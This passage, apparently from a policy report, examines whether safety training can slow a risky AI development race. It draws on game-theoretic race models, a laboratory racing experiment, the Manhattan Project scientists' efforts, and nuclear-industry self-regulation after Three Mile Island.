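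The firms also have to begin in time. If capability is already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means losing growth for a long time while the danger remains, so the firms prefer to race. An early training course could therefore have an effect that the same course would not have later.

Finally, companies have to be able to see what their rivals are doing. They often have more advanced models in-house than the ones they sell, so a rival may discover a breach only after a delay. In the middle range of risk, if the hazard's ceiling is low enough, pacing survives only when this delay is short, because a longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Outside evaluators with access to internal models could shorten the delay. Staff training could do so only if staff were free to tell outsiders what they saw.

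The model has only two firms, both extremely good at calculating. The safety threshold also rises at the same speed whatever they do, so neither can make its product safer by investing in safety work.

### Three labs and a prize for arriving first

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race between three labs and calculates how it changes when every lab has to do more safety research, or when that research becomes more productive. The labs pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers. In the basic race, the safety share is fixed at 5%, and each lab chooses only the share for research on stronger models, which stays constant throughout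 the race.

More capable models are more dangerous, but safety knowledge reduces the danger. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Slowing down helps because people know more about controlling each new level of capability when it arrives.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. The labs also compete for a prize worth half of the industry's value. A lab with a one-year lead over both rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

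Consider a lab that is thinking about arriving one month later:

1. If every lab delayed by a month, the industry's cumulative hazard would fall by 8.3 hundredths. This would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.
2. A single lab contributes only a third of the hazard, so its own delay reduces the total by about 2.75 hundredths.
3. The delay costs the lab 0.25 hundredths of its expected value because money that comes later is worth less. It costs another 2.5 because rivals become more likely to win the prize.
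4. The cost and the benefit are equal, so the lab stays at its current speed.

A common rule that limits all competitors at once changes this calculation. Each lab's chance at the prize stays the same, so each lab weighs the full benefit of 8.3 against a loss of only 0.25. Together, the labs do best to keep slowing until another month of delay reduces the hazard by no more than 0.25 hundredths.

In the model, takeoff lasts 18 months when the labs race and 69 months under the common rule. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 6%. The rule is drastic, since the labs would devote only 0.06% of their computing power to stronger models, compared with 50% in the race. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the probability of catastrophe would be 47%.

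#### What each kind of training would do

Gan does not discuss training for developers, but several of his calculations match the things it might change.

| Change from the three-lab race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No change | 75% |
| Safety research becomes 25% more productive at every lab | 66% |
| Safety research becomes twice as productive at every lab | 44% |
| One lab slows to the pace of the common rule | 57% |
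| Every lab gives 25% of its computing power to safety | 53.6% |
| Every lab counts all the hazard its own research adds | 33% |
| A common rule limits every lab's research on stronger models | 6% |

If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their speed, the probability would fall from 75% to 63%. But safer development makes speed less risky, so the labs raise the share of computing power they devote to stronger models from 50% to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tests, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the gain, so the public still gets most of the benefit of better-trained researchers.

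Restraint by one lab lowers the probability less than the same restraint by all three. When one lab slows to the common-rule pace, its two rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The probability falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the common rule would bring. If one lab makes a milder cut, to a 10% research share, the probability falls to 68%, compared with 52% if a rule imposed that share on all three.

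If training instead persuades every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, five times the original share, the labs then race as fast as their remaining computing power allows, and the probability falls from 75.0% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a coordinated limit on speed, it would be 4.1%. The extra safety work helps in both cases, but it helps much more when the labs give it time to accumulate.

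Training would help most if it changed what all the labs care about. If each lab counted the whole hazard its own research adds, instead of a third, the labs would cut their research share to 3.1% without any rule, and the probability would fall to 33%, even though they would still be competing for the prize. However, as in the two-firm game, the people who set the pace at every lab would have to change their minds.

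#### An accord without a speed limit

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which companies committed to safety controls and outside audits. The Accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in the model each lab gains as much from speeding up as it would without the agreement, and the race doesn't slow down.

The audits could still reduce risk by getting companies to do more or better safety work. In Gan's same calculations, this benefit is limited. The figure is 53.6% when a quarter of computing power goes to safety, and any gain in productivity is partly lost. He does not measure how well auditors or board committees would do their jobs. Making the Accord's terms legally binding would not fix the problem he identifies, because each lab would still choose its own speed.

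He finds one way to slow the race besides a common rule. If every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish, so this finding is more useful for understanding what drives the race than as a policy.

#### How much rests on the inputs

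The 18 months and the 75% are illustrative inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan says they are not estimates of any lab's abilities or of the real risk. He also assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into stronger models, then sets the strength of the competition so that they choose to do so. Because he assumes a race and uses the model to work out what could be driving it, the model cannot be evidence that companies race.

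When the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a shared rule lowers it to 3.8%, so the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The contest for the prize also matters less in this milder case. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in the original case and 69% in the milder one. If the labs first learn to count all the hazard they add, removing the contest then closes only 39% and 20%. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65% of the gap to the contest in the original case and 44% in the milder one.

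If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes labs choose the assumed speed. If the contest keeps its original strength, labs race even faster. The probability of catastrophe also rises from 53% with two competing labs to 81% with four.

The labs in the model also never change their research share and earn nothing from current customers. A real company could slow down after a frightening test result or because a big customer threatened to leave. Leaving out these possibilities probably makes the race look harder to stop than it is, although a company could equally speed up after seeing a rival succeed.

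### Races between states

A national law can bind companies, but states have no common government to bind them. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that race to use a risky technology but can learn more about it by waiting. A state that is behind has a particular reason not to wait, because its rival may win in the meantime.

The payoffs from *Racing to the Precipice* show when such a laggard would deploy a dangerous system. Suppose its system has a 40% chance of causing a disaster if it deploys now. If it waits, the leader will deploy a system with a 5% chance of causing one. Deploying is worth 0.6 to the laggard, and waiting is worth 0.95 × (1 − *e*), where *e* is its enmity towards the leader. The laggard therefore deploys if its enmity is above about 0.37. At an enmity of 0.2 it would wait, since the leader's success is worth 0.8 times as much to it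 as its own.

At an enmity of 0.8, the laggard would deploy even with an 80% chance of disaster. Better technical training for its scientists would hardly affect that decision. If the government believed the risk was 10% and its scientists showed that it was really 40%, the government would still deploy. A reason to believe that the rival's success would be tolerable might affect the decision more than a better risk estimate.

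In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, information about rivals increases the danger. In one case, two teams have an enmity of 0.8 and capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.625. If both teams know both capabilities, the winner's safety level averages only about 0.41, even in the safest equilibria.

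Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that the effect of such information depends on the size of the gap. States that discover they are far apart can relax, while those that discover they are close have more reason to take risks. The averages above include the same pattern, with a known gap of 0.7 allowing the leader a safety level of 0.875 and one of 0.1 allowing only 0.125.

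This seems to conflict with the argument that outside evaluators make pacing easier, but the two cases differ mostly in what the parties can do with the information. A team that chooses its safety level once can use news about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that can keep adjusting their safety levels can also use it to check that a rival is keeping to an agreement. Inspections under an agreement might therefore help, even though publishing intelligence estimates of who is ahead might do harm.

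### What rewards caution

All these models assume a large reward for speed. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe incentives for safety. Customers pay more for products they trust. Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, and regulators can fine it or keep its product off the market. Many people who run companies also don't want to hurt anyone.

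Being first may not be worth much, either. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research. Askell and colleagues cite researchers who argue that these advantages often outweigh the benefits of arriving first, and say their own analysis covers more pessimistic scenarios. They also ask why drug companies, which profit from getting to market quickly, do not all abandon safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies bear much of the cost of unsafe products.

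Askell and colleagues think the same forces are weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge a complex model, and developers struggle to measure its risks. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. A catastrophe could also cost more than the company is worth, which limits how much liability can deter it. In the two-firm game, the public loss had to exceed 350 to outweigh a prize of 100 whatever the rival did, and a court could not collect that much from a firm whose main asset was the prize. Compulsory insurance might cover some of the difference, but Askell and colleagues doubt that insurers could cover the largest losses.

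They do not conclude that a race is inevitable. A company compares what it expects from caution with what it expects from haste, given how likely it thinks its rivals are to be cautious. Five conditions make caution more attractive:

- The company trusts its rivals to be cautious as well.
- It gains a lot if everyone is cautious.
- It loses little if it is cautious and a rival is not.
- It gains little by being hasty when a rival is cautious.
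- It expects to lose a lot if everyone is hasty.

Safety training can directly affect the first and last of these. It can teach people how bad a careless race would be, and if rival companies' staff take similar courses, each company may have more reason to trust the others. Askell and colleagues recommend something close to this. They want to correct the belief that safety risks can be ignored, and they note that cooperation may depend on each party knowing that the others share its concern.

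How much a company must trust its rival before caution becomes the better choice depends on the risk of disaster. In the two-firm game with a 60% risk of disaster from each hasty firm, caution is better if a firm thinks its rival is more than 22% likely to be cautious. With a 10% risk, haste is better even if the firm is certain its rival will be cautious. Trust-building courses would be very worthwhile at the higher risk, but they would not help at the lower one unless something else reduced the reward for haste.

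The remaining three conditions depend largely on contracts, customers and law. A government that fined hasty firms, or a group of large customers that refused to buy untested systems, could change the payoffs for everyone. Trained people would still be useful, since somebody has to know what adequate testing involves. Askell and colleagues therefore give a reason to treat training and outside incentives as complementary, though they caution that badly designed regulation can also increase risks.

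### A laboratory race

Models describe what calculating players would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and had them play a race for money in pairs, with each person acting for a company developing a technology. The main regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe. A Safe move took a player one step forward, and an Unsafe move one and a half. If both played Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both played Unsafe, each earned 2. When they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split them.

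A player who won or tied could suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players could see their accumulated risk on screen every round.

Players had an obvious reason to play Unsafe. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. If one of them played Unsafe once, that player would win outright. Even if the maximum chance of a setback were 90%, that player's chance would be only 10%, and they could expect about 99 points.

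#### What predicted unsafe play

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them after seeing the results. They expected more Safe play with a 90% maximum risk than with 60%, but found no significant difference. From the second round on, participants played Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They had also expected participants' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how they played, but it did not.

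The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model had predicted. Participants in that group played Unsafe 64% of the time. The level of risk may matter somewhat, but the difference shrank and was no longer significant once the regressions controlled for the players' characteristics.

The more interesting findings came from exploratory analysis of patterns the researchers had not registered in advance. Players were more likely to play Unsafe in the round after a rival did. In the fullest regression, if a player had just played Safe and the gap in the race was average, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 80% higher when the rival had just played Unsafe. A player who would otherwise have switched half the time would then switch about 65% of the time.

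Players who fell behind were also more likely to play Unsafe, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The relationship applied when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. It was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out players' first moves (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were ahead played Unsafe slightly more often. The effect of the rival's move is better supported, although it just missed statistical significance in the model the researchers had registered (*p* = 0.057).

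None of these patterns establishes cause and effect. A player's move depends on everything that has happened in the race, so what looks like a response to the rival's last move may partly be a response to earlier events. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the models. If people become careless in response to a careless rival, one untrained competitor could undo some of the caution that another had learned.

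#### What the experiment leaves open

The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk. In the races that worry AI researchers, the harm would fall largely on other people. If Unsafe moves could have cost a stranger money, participants might have been more careful, or they might have been less careful because the loss would not have been theirs.

The stakes were small too. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of up to £5. They were members of the public recruited online, and their careers didn't depend on the result. It is unclear whether a chief executive with billions of dollars at stake would respond more strongly to a rival or think more carefully first.

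Most importantly, no group received safety training. Participants had to pass a test on the rules and could see their own risk at every step, so ignorance of the numbers is unlikely to explain all their Unsafe moves. But a table of probabilities doesn't show people what past disasters looked like or give them practice in resisting pressure, as a safety course might.

A follow-up could randomly assign neither, one or both players in each pair to take a course, and make setbacks cost an outsider money. If training one player also made the rival safer, the case for training individual companies would be much stronger. If only pairs with two trained players stayed Safe, training the whole industry would matter more than training any single company well.

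## The atomic scientists, 1942–1950

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is probably the best-documented case of experts who understood a danger while working in a race between states. Its scientists took no safety course, but they knew more about the weapon than any course could have taught them, and some thought hard about its consequences. They used their knowledge to settle one frightening question almost completely, but it had much less effect on decisions about whether to keep building the bomb, use it, or build a bigger one.

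### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might make hydrogen in the air and water fuse into helium. The energy released could heat the surrounding air until it reacted too, and the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, took the possibility very seriously. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his view that it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life.

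Teller and another physicist, Emil Konopinski, compared how fast a pocket of extremely hot air would gain energy from nuclear reactions with how fast its fast-moving electrons would lose energy as radiation. Most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the pocket cools and the reaction dies out.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller (1946), in *Ignition of the atmosphere with nuclear bombs*, found that the energy losses always exceeded the gains. They thought nitrogen was the most dangerous part of the air, but nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react. They therefore assumed a worst case, in which the nuclei had an effective target area of two barns, a unit used in nuclear physics. Experiments that fired neutrons and alpha particles at nitrogen had found values no larger than about an eighth of a barn.

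The safety margin shrank as the air got hotter. At about 100 billion degrees, the energy losses were less than three times the gains. But only a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres could heat enough air to that temperature, and in such a large region the escaping light would take even more energy from the electrons. The three physicists concluded that a chain reaction through the air was impossible with any such bomb. They still asked for further work, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

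By the time of that report, three atomic bombs had exploded. Hackaday dates Teller and Konopinski's findings to about six months before the first test in July 1945, so the physicists probably had the main result before the test. In a 1991 interview that undefined314 quotes on Physics Forums, their colleague Hans Bethe recalled that Konopinski's work had put the question "really at rest".

Physicists inside the project had raised the question, done the calculation and judged the answer good enough. Because the work was secret, nobody outside could check it, including the billions of people who would have died if it was wrong. Teller was hardly a neutral judge either, since he later became a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb. The result is persuasive, though, because the physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure and still found that the fire would go out.

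The result of the calculation also allowed the work to continue. If it had shown a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, the project's leaders would have faced a much harder choice, and Compton's remark is only weak evidence that they would have stopped.

### The German bomb that never came

Many of the scientists had joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory from Britain, had convinced himself that the Allies needed one only to deter Hitler. *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes Rotblat's essay, where he wrote that he had never imagined using the bomb, even against the Germans.

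In March 1944, Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Rotblat was shocked but stayed. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he explained that the Germans might still have found a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project, and he asked to leave.

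Few of Rotblat's colleagues seem to have thought the news was a reason to stop. In *Rotblat Account*, he lists the explanations they gave him, some much later. Most often, they said they were curious to see whether their predictions would come true and wanted to debate the bomb's use only after a test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists on the project had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

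It is not clear how many of them knew what Rotblat knew. In June 1945, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" about German progress until the last day of the war in Europe. They had either not seen the evidence or not been convinced by it.

The head of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving. Security agents had compiled a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He easily refuted the accusation, but he had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, which left him vulnerable. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

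Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed. His departure had no visible effect on the project's progress. Other physicists remained, and because his reasons were secret, his resignation could not start a debate among them. People who have resigned from AI companies over safety have often been able to explain their reasons publicly.

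### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

On 1 June 1945, the Interim Committee, a group advising the government on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton told his staff about the committee's findings. *The Manhattan Project* describes him as convinced that scientists should play a large part in the decision, and some scientists in Chicago immediately tried to do so.

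A committee of seven led by the physicist James Franck finished its report on 11 June. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might then use the bomb against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

The report's main concern was the arms race that would follow. Scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics, so secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years. Franck and colleagues expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome that lead and eight to ten to catch up fully, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. They thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control nuclear weapons. They also wanted inspectors to limit or track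 the world's uranium, because no country could stake its existence on trusting other countries to keep a signed agreement.

The committee's more competitive fallback argument was that, if international control looked unlikely, the United States should delay revealing the bomb so that its lead could grow before the arms race began.

Franck took the report to Washington the next day. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he gave the report to an assistant. Compton added a cover note objecting that the report left out the lives the bomb might save, and that unless the bomb was used, the world would have no adequate warning of what a future war would bring. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report.

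Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, whom the government did listen to, disagreed with Franck. They made up the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel. On 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". But they wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, and to ask how the countries could cooperate.

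The panel understood the bomb at least as well as Franck's committee. The two groups disagreed about how Japan would react to a demonstration and whether an attack would make later agreements easier or harder. The panel said that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving such problems. Its memo mentioned that some colleagues favoured a demonstration, so the idea reached the Interim Committee, but only in a short summary by people who opposed it.

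Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then tried to petition President Truman directly. The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war, and gathered 59 signatures in Chicago. Szilard also sent it to colleagues at the Los Alamos and Oak Ridge project sites, and reminded them in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* that people were condemning Germans for failing to protest Nazi crimes.

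To win more support, Szilard made the request conditional. His final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Seventy people in Chicago signed, including Szilard. The Nuclear Museum reports another 67 signatures at Oak Ridge.

The petition never reached Truman. Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it to Groves through Kenneth Nichols, an army officer. The Nuclear Museum says Groves held it until August, when Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that the officials wanted to retaliate. That is plausible, though the labels alone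 do not prove it.

### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

In September 1949, Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. This weapon, known as the "Super", would use an atomic bomb to start a much larger fusion reaction.

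Unlike Szilard, these scientists sat on an official body, the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, and the commission had asked for their opinion. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. The bomb would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs, and only the difficulty of delivering it would limit its power.

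All eight members present opposed a crash programme. The same report recommended more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use and suggested that the country could produce more nuclear material, so they did not object to nuclear weapons in general. But they thought the Super would be useful mainly for killing enormous numbers of civilians. Six members, including Oppenheimer, said the United States should never build it. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. Fermi, who had seen no alternative to using the bomb in 1945, now called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light".

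The five atomic energy commissioners split three to two against going ahead. Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, sent Truman their views. All five accepted the same technical premises, which included these:

- The Soviets could probably build a Super in about the same time as the Americans.
- The United States would probably be able to detect their first test.
- Building Supers might not greatly increase the area that American bombs could destroy by 1956.

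The advisers and commissioners disagreed about what to do if the Soviets went ahead. The six advisers thought the United States should still hold back, because its existing stock of atomic bombs could answer an attack. Fermi and Rabi also counted on that stock, but they hoped a pledge, with detection as a check, would hold the Soviets back. Gordon Dean, one of the two dissenting commissioners, thought renouncing the weapon would give the Soviets a potential monopoly. He wanted to approach them secretly about international control and build the Super if talks failed. Henry Smyth, who voted with the majority, argued that the United States could reverse a decision to wait more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

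The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, sided with the minority. *H-Bomb, Decision to Build* recounts that they told the Secretary of Defense that the scientists had no business advising on strategy and that the Soviets would not hesitate to build the weapon. On 31 January 1950, Truman (1950) announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that he had told the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The New York Review of Books reports that he secretly ordered an all-out effort in March.

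After the government declassified most of the committee's advice in 1974, the weapons physicist Herbert York judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct. But even if it was right about American security, Moscow might not have agreed to a pledge, or kept it.

Giving the advice later counted against Oppenheimer. At his 1954 security hearing, a lawyer pressed him on whether he had opposed the hydrogen bomb itself or only a crash programme. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed the exchange. He lost his security clearance that year.

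### Secrecy, authority and beliefs about the rival

Secrecy was the scientists' main obstacle in 1944 and 1945. It kept Rotblat from persuading his colleagues and kept Franck and Szilard from appealing to the public. When the government let Franck's committee publish its report in 1946, it still required cuts. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the report, remembered feeling that a "soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists, so that they could talk to Washington but never got a reaction.

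More openness would not have given the scientists the authority to decide. In 1949, Truman had their advice and knew which famous physicists had given it, but he was free to reject it. A better understanding of the weapon would hardly have strengthened the scientists' position, because they already understood it best.

Beliefs about a rival affected what people with authority did more when they raised fear than when they eased it. About four months after announcing that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb, Truman backed the development of a hydrogen bomb. But when the Germans turned out not to have a bomb, the project's leaders kept it going, citing Japan and the Soviet Union. These are only two events, and the war with Japan was a real reason to continue. Still, they suggest that correcting an exaggerated fear of a rival may not be enough to stop a race once people have other reasons to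 keep racing. Similarly, in the models of races between states, a government can keep taking risks after its scientists have corrected its view of the danger.

### What the scientists achieved later

One reply is that this history stops too early, because many of the same scientists later helped bring about arms control. Franck's committee was essentially the basis of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, founded in 1945. Rabinowitch edited it until his death in 1973, and its first chairman, John Simpson, had signed Szilard's petition. In Britain, Rotblat helped set up the Atomic Scientists Association, which ran a travelling exhibition, the Atom Train, to teach the public about the benefits and dangers of nuclear energy. His work with the philosopher Bertrand Russell led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to reduce the nuclear danger.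 Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

These institutions partly overcame two of the earlier obstacles. The *Bulletin* let scientists argue in public, and Pugwash let them talk to people on the other side. Governments still made the decisions, and it is hard to say how much the scientists contributed to any treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not agree to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere until 1963, long after both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. Expert knowledge probably helped to limit the arms race, but slowly, and largely through organisations outside the weapons laboratories.

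The atomic scientists had one state employer, so an American physicist who objected could not take the same work to a more careful competitor. An AI developer often can, and a company that loses enough good people may have to respond. But the atomic project also had a single chain of command that could have stopped all American work at once, while no AI company's chief executive can stop the whole industry.

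The scientists of 1945 also worked under threat of prosecution for revealing secrets, and more people died each month the war continued. Most AI developers face much less coercion, even if they have signed confidentiality agreements. The atomic project also had no customers or investors to lose, whereas an AI company may lose both by delaying a product. But the project lacked the pressure for safety that customers and courts can put on a company.

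The advisers of 1949 could also say that the hydrogen bomb had no known peaceful use. Because AI has many peaceful uses, delaying a model can deprive people of benefits, and the case for caution has to outweigh that loss.

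## Nuclear power plants and the Boeing 737 MAX

Shutting a reactor or delaying an airliner also deprives people of something useful. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers have far more experience with safety training than AI developers. Since 1979, US nuclear plants have combined training with inspections that reach the chief executive. Boeing also had highly trained engineers, and some asked the right questions about the 737 MAX. The company still sold the plane with a flaw that led to two crashes and killed 346 passengers and crew.

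### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The emergency pumps started automatically. But the operators had learned to worry about overfilling the system, and an instrument reading made it look nearly full, so they cut the flow. About half of the reactor core melted.

President Carter's commission of inquiry, led by John Kemeny, concluded that the Three Mile Island accident would have been minor if the operators had left the pumps alone. It also found that their training had prepared them for normal operation but paid too little attention to serious accidents. *Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reviewed eight investigations. Most investigators agreed that inadequate training was one cause among several, along with faulty equipment, poor design and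 inadequate procedures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had known about many of these problems for some time but had not considered most of them important.

In September 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators there had also cut back the pumps. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that this could damage the core of a reactor at full power, and asked for new instructions to operators. The company had not sent them when the Three Mile Island accident happened. The operators needed better training, but the engineer who knew what to teach them had been unable to get his own company to pass it on.

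### How the industry polices itself

The companies that owned nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Each plant must run training programmes for its operators, maintenance workers and engineers, and a separate board decides every few years whether to renew their accreditation. Control-room operators also need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and must keep rehearsing emergencies in a simulator for as long as they hold it. These requirements are much more demanding than the one-off exam for investment advisers.

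INPO sends inspection teams to plants, including experienced staff on loan from other companies. Between visits, it collects data on everything from individual components to power history. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place explains that a station with three reactors can compare them with one another, while its head office can compare its plants with the rest of the industry. If INPO finds a large enough gap, it writes up an area for improvement.

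INPO gives each plant a numerical grade, and chief executives learn at a conference with their peers how their plants compare. In a presentation for CISAC, a Stanford research centre, former INPO head James Ellis listed the conference, the grades and pressure from the rest of the industry among the reasons INPO works. Slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, add that a plant's rating affects what it pays for insurance. INPO can also take its complaints to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to new management or a shutdown. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, but it had more authority after a review by senior executives.

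Even so, INPO has sometimes needed the regulator's help. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect before the NRC shut the plant in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the chief executive soon retired. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a White House commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

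### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors became much more reliable. In 1980, safety systems unexpectedly shut down a typical reactor about seven times a year, but by the early 1990s this happened fewer than two times a year. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% in 2002. The shutdown rate is the better indicator of safety, because each unexpected shutdown means that something has gone wrong and tests the safety equipment.

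The United States has also had no reactor accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979, in more than 4,000 reactor-years of operation. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it sounds. If the true rate of such accidents had always been one in 4,000 reactor-years, and Three Mile Island was early bad luck, there would still have been about a 37% chance of no accident over the next 4,000 reactor-years.

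INPO probably contributed to the fall in shutdowns, but it is hard to say how much. After the accident, the NRC also required better emergency procedures and control rooms, and the plants gained experience. Every US utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so there is no similar group of plants outside it for comparison. INPO's reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether plants with bad grades improved. INPO even worked with the NRC to prepare the official account of the industry's safety, *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026).

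### Did it work only because the plants were monopolies?

Most of the utilities that founded INPO were regional monopolies. State regulators set their prices and often let them recover the cost of safety measures from customers. A utility also lost nothing by telling another how it had fixed a pump. If these conditions explain INPO's success, there is little reason to expect similar success among companies that compete.

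From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of US reactors to independent producers that had to compete, which offers a test of whether competition makes reactors less safe. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed at these reactors with how it changed at the rest. It found that safety improved after the sales and that the reactors generated more electricity. In an article for a wider audience, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, Hausman explains that managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents because a reactor that has shut down has no electricity to sell.

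Other researchers dispute how much safety improved. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai corrected what they considered problems in this research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. But even by Lei and Tsai's account, the sales did not make the reactors noticeably less safe. An edie article, *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*, describes a study of US airlines and railways and the British nuclear industry that also found no evidence of widespread safety lapses after deregulation.

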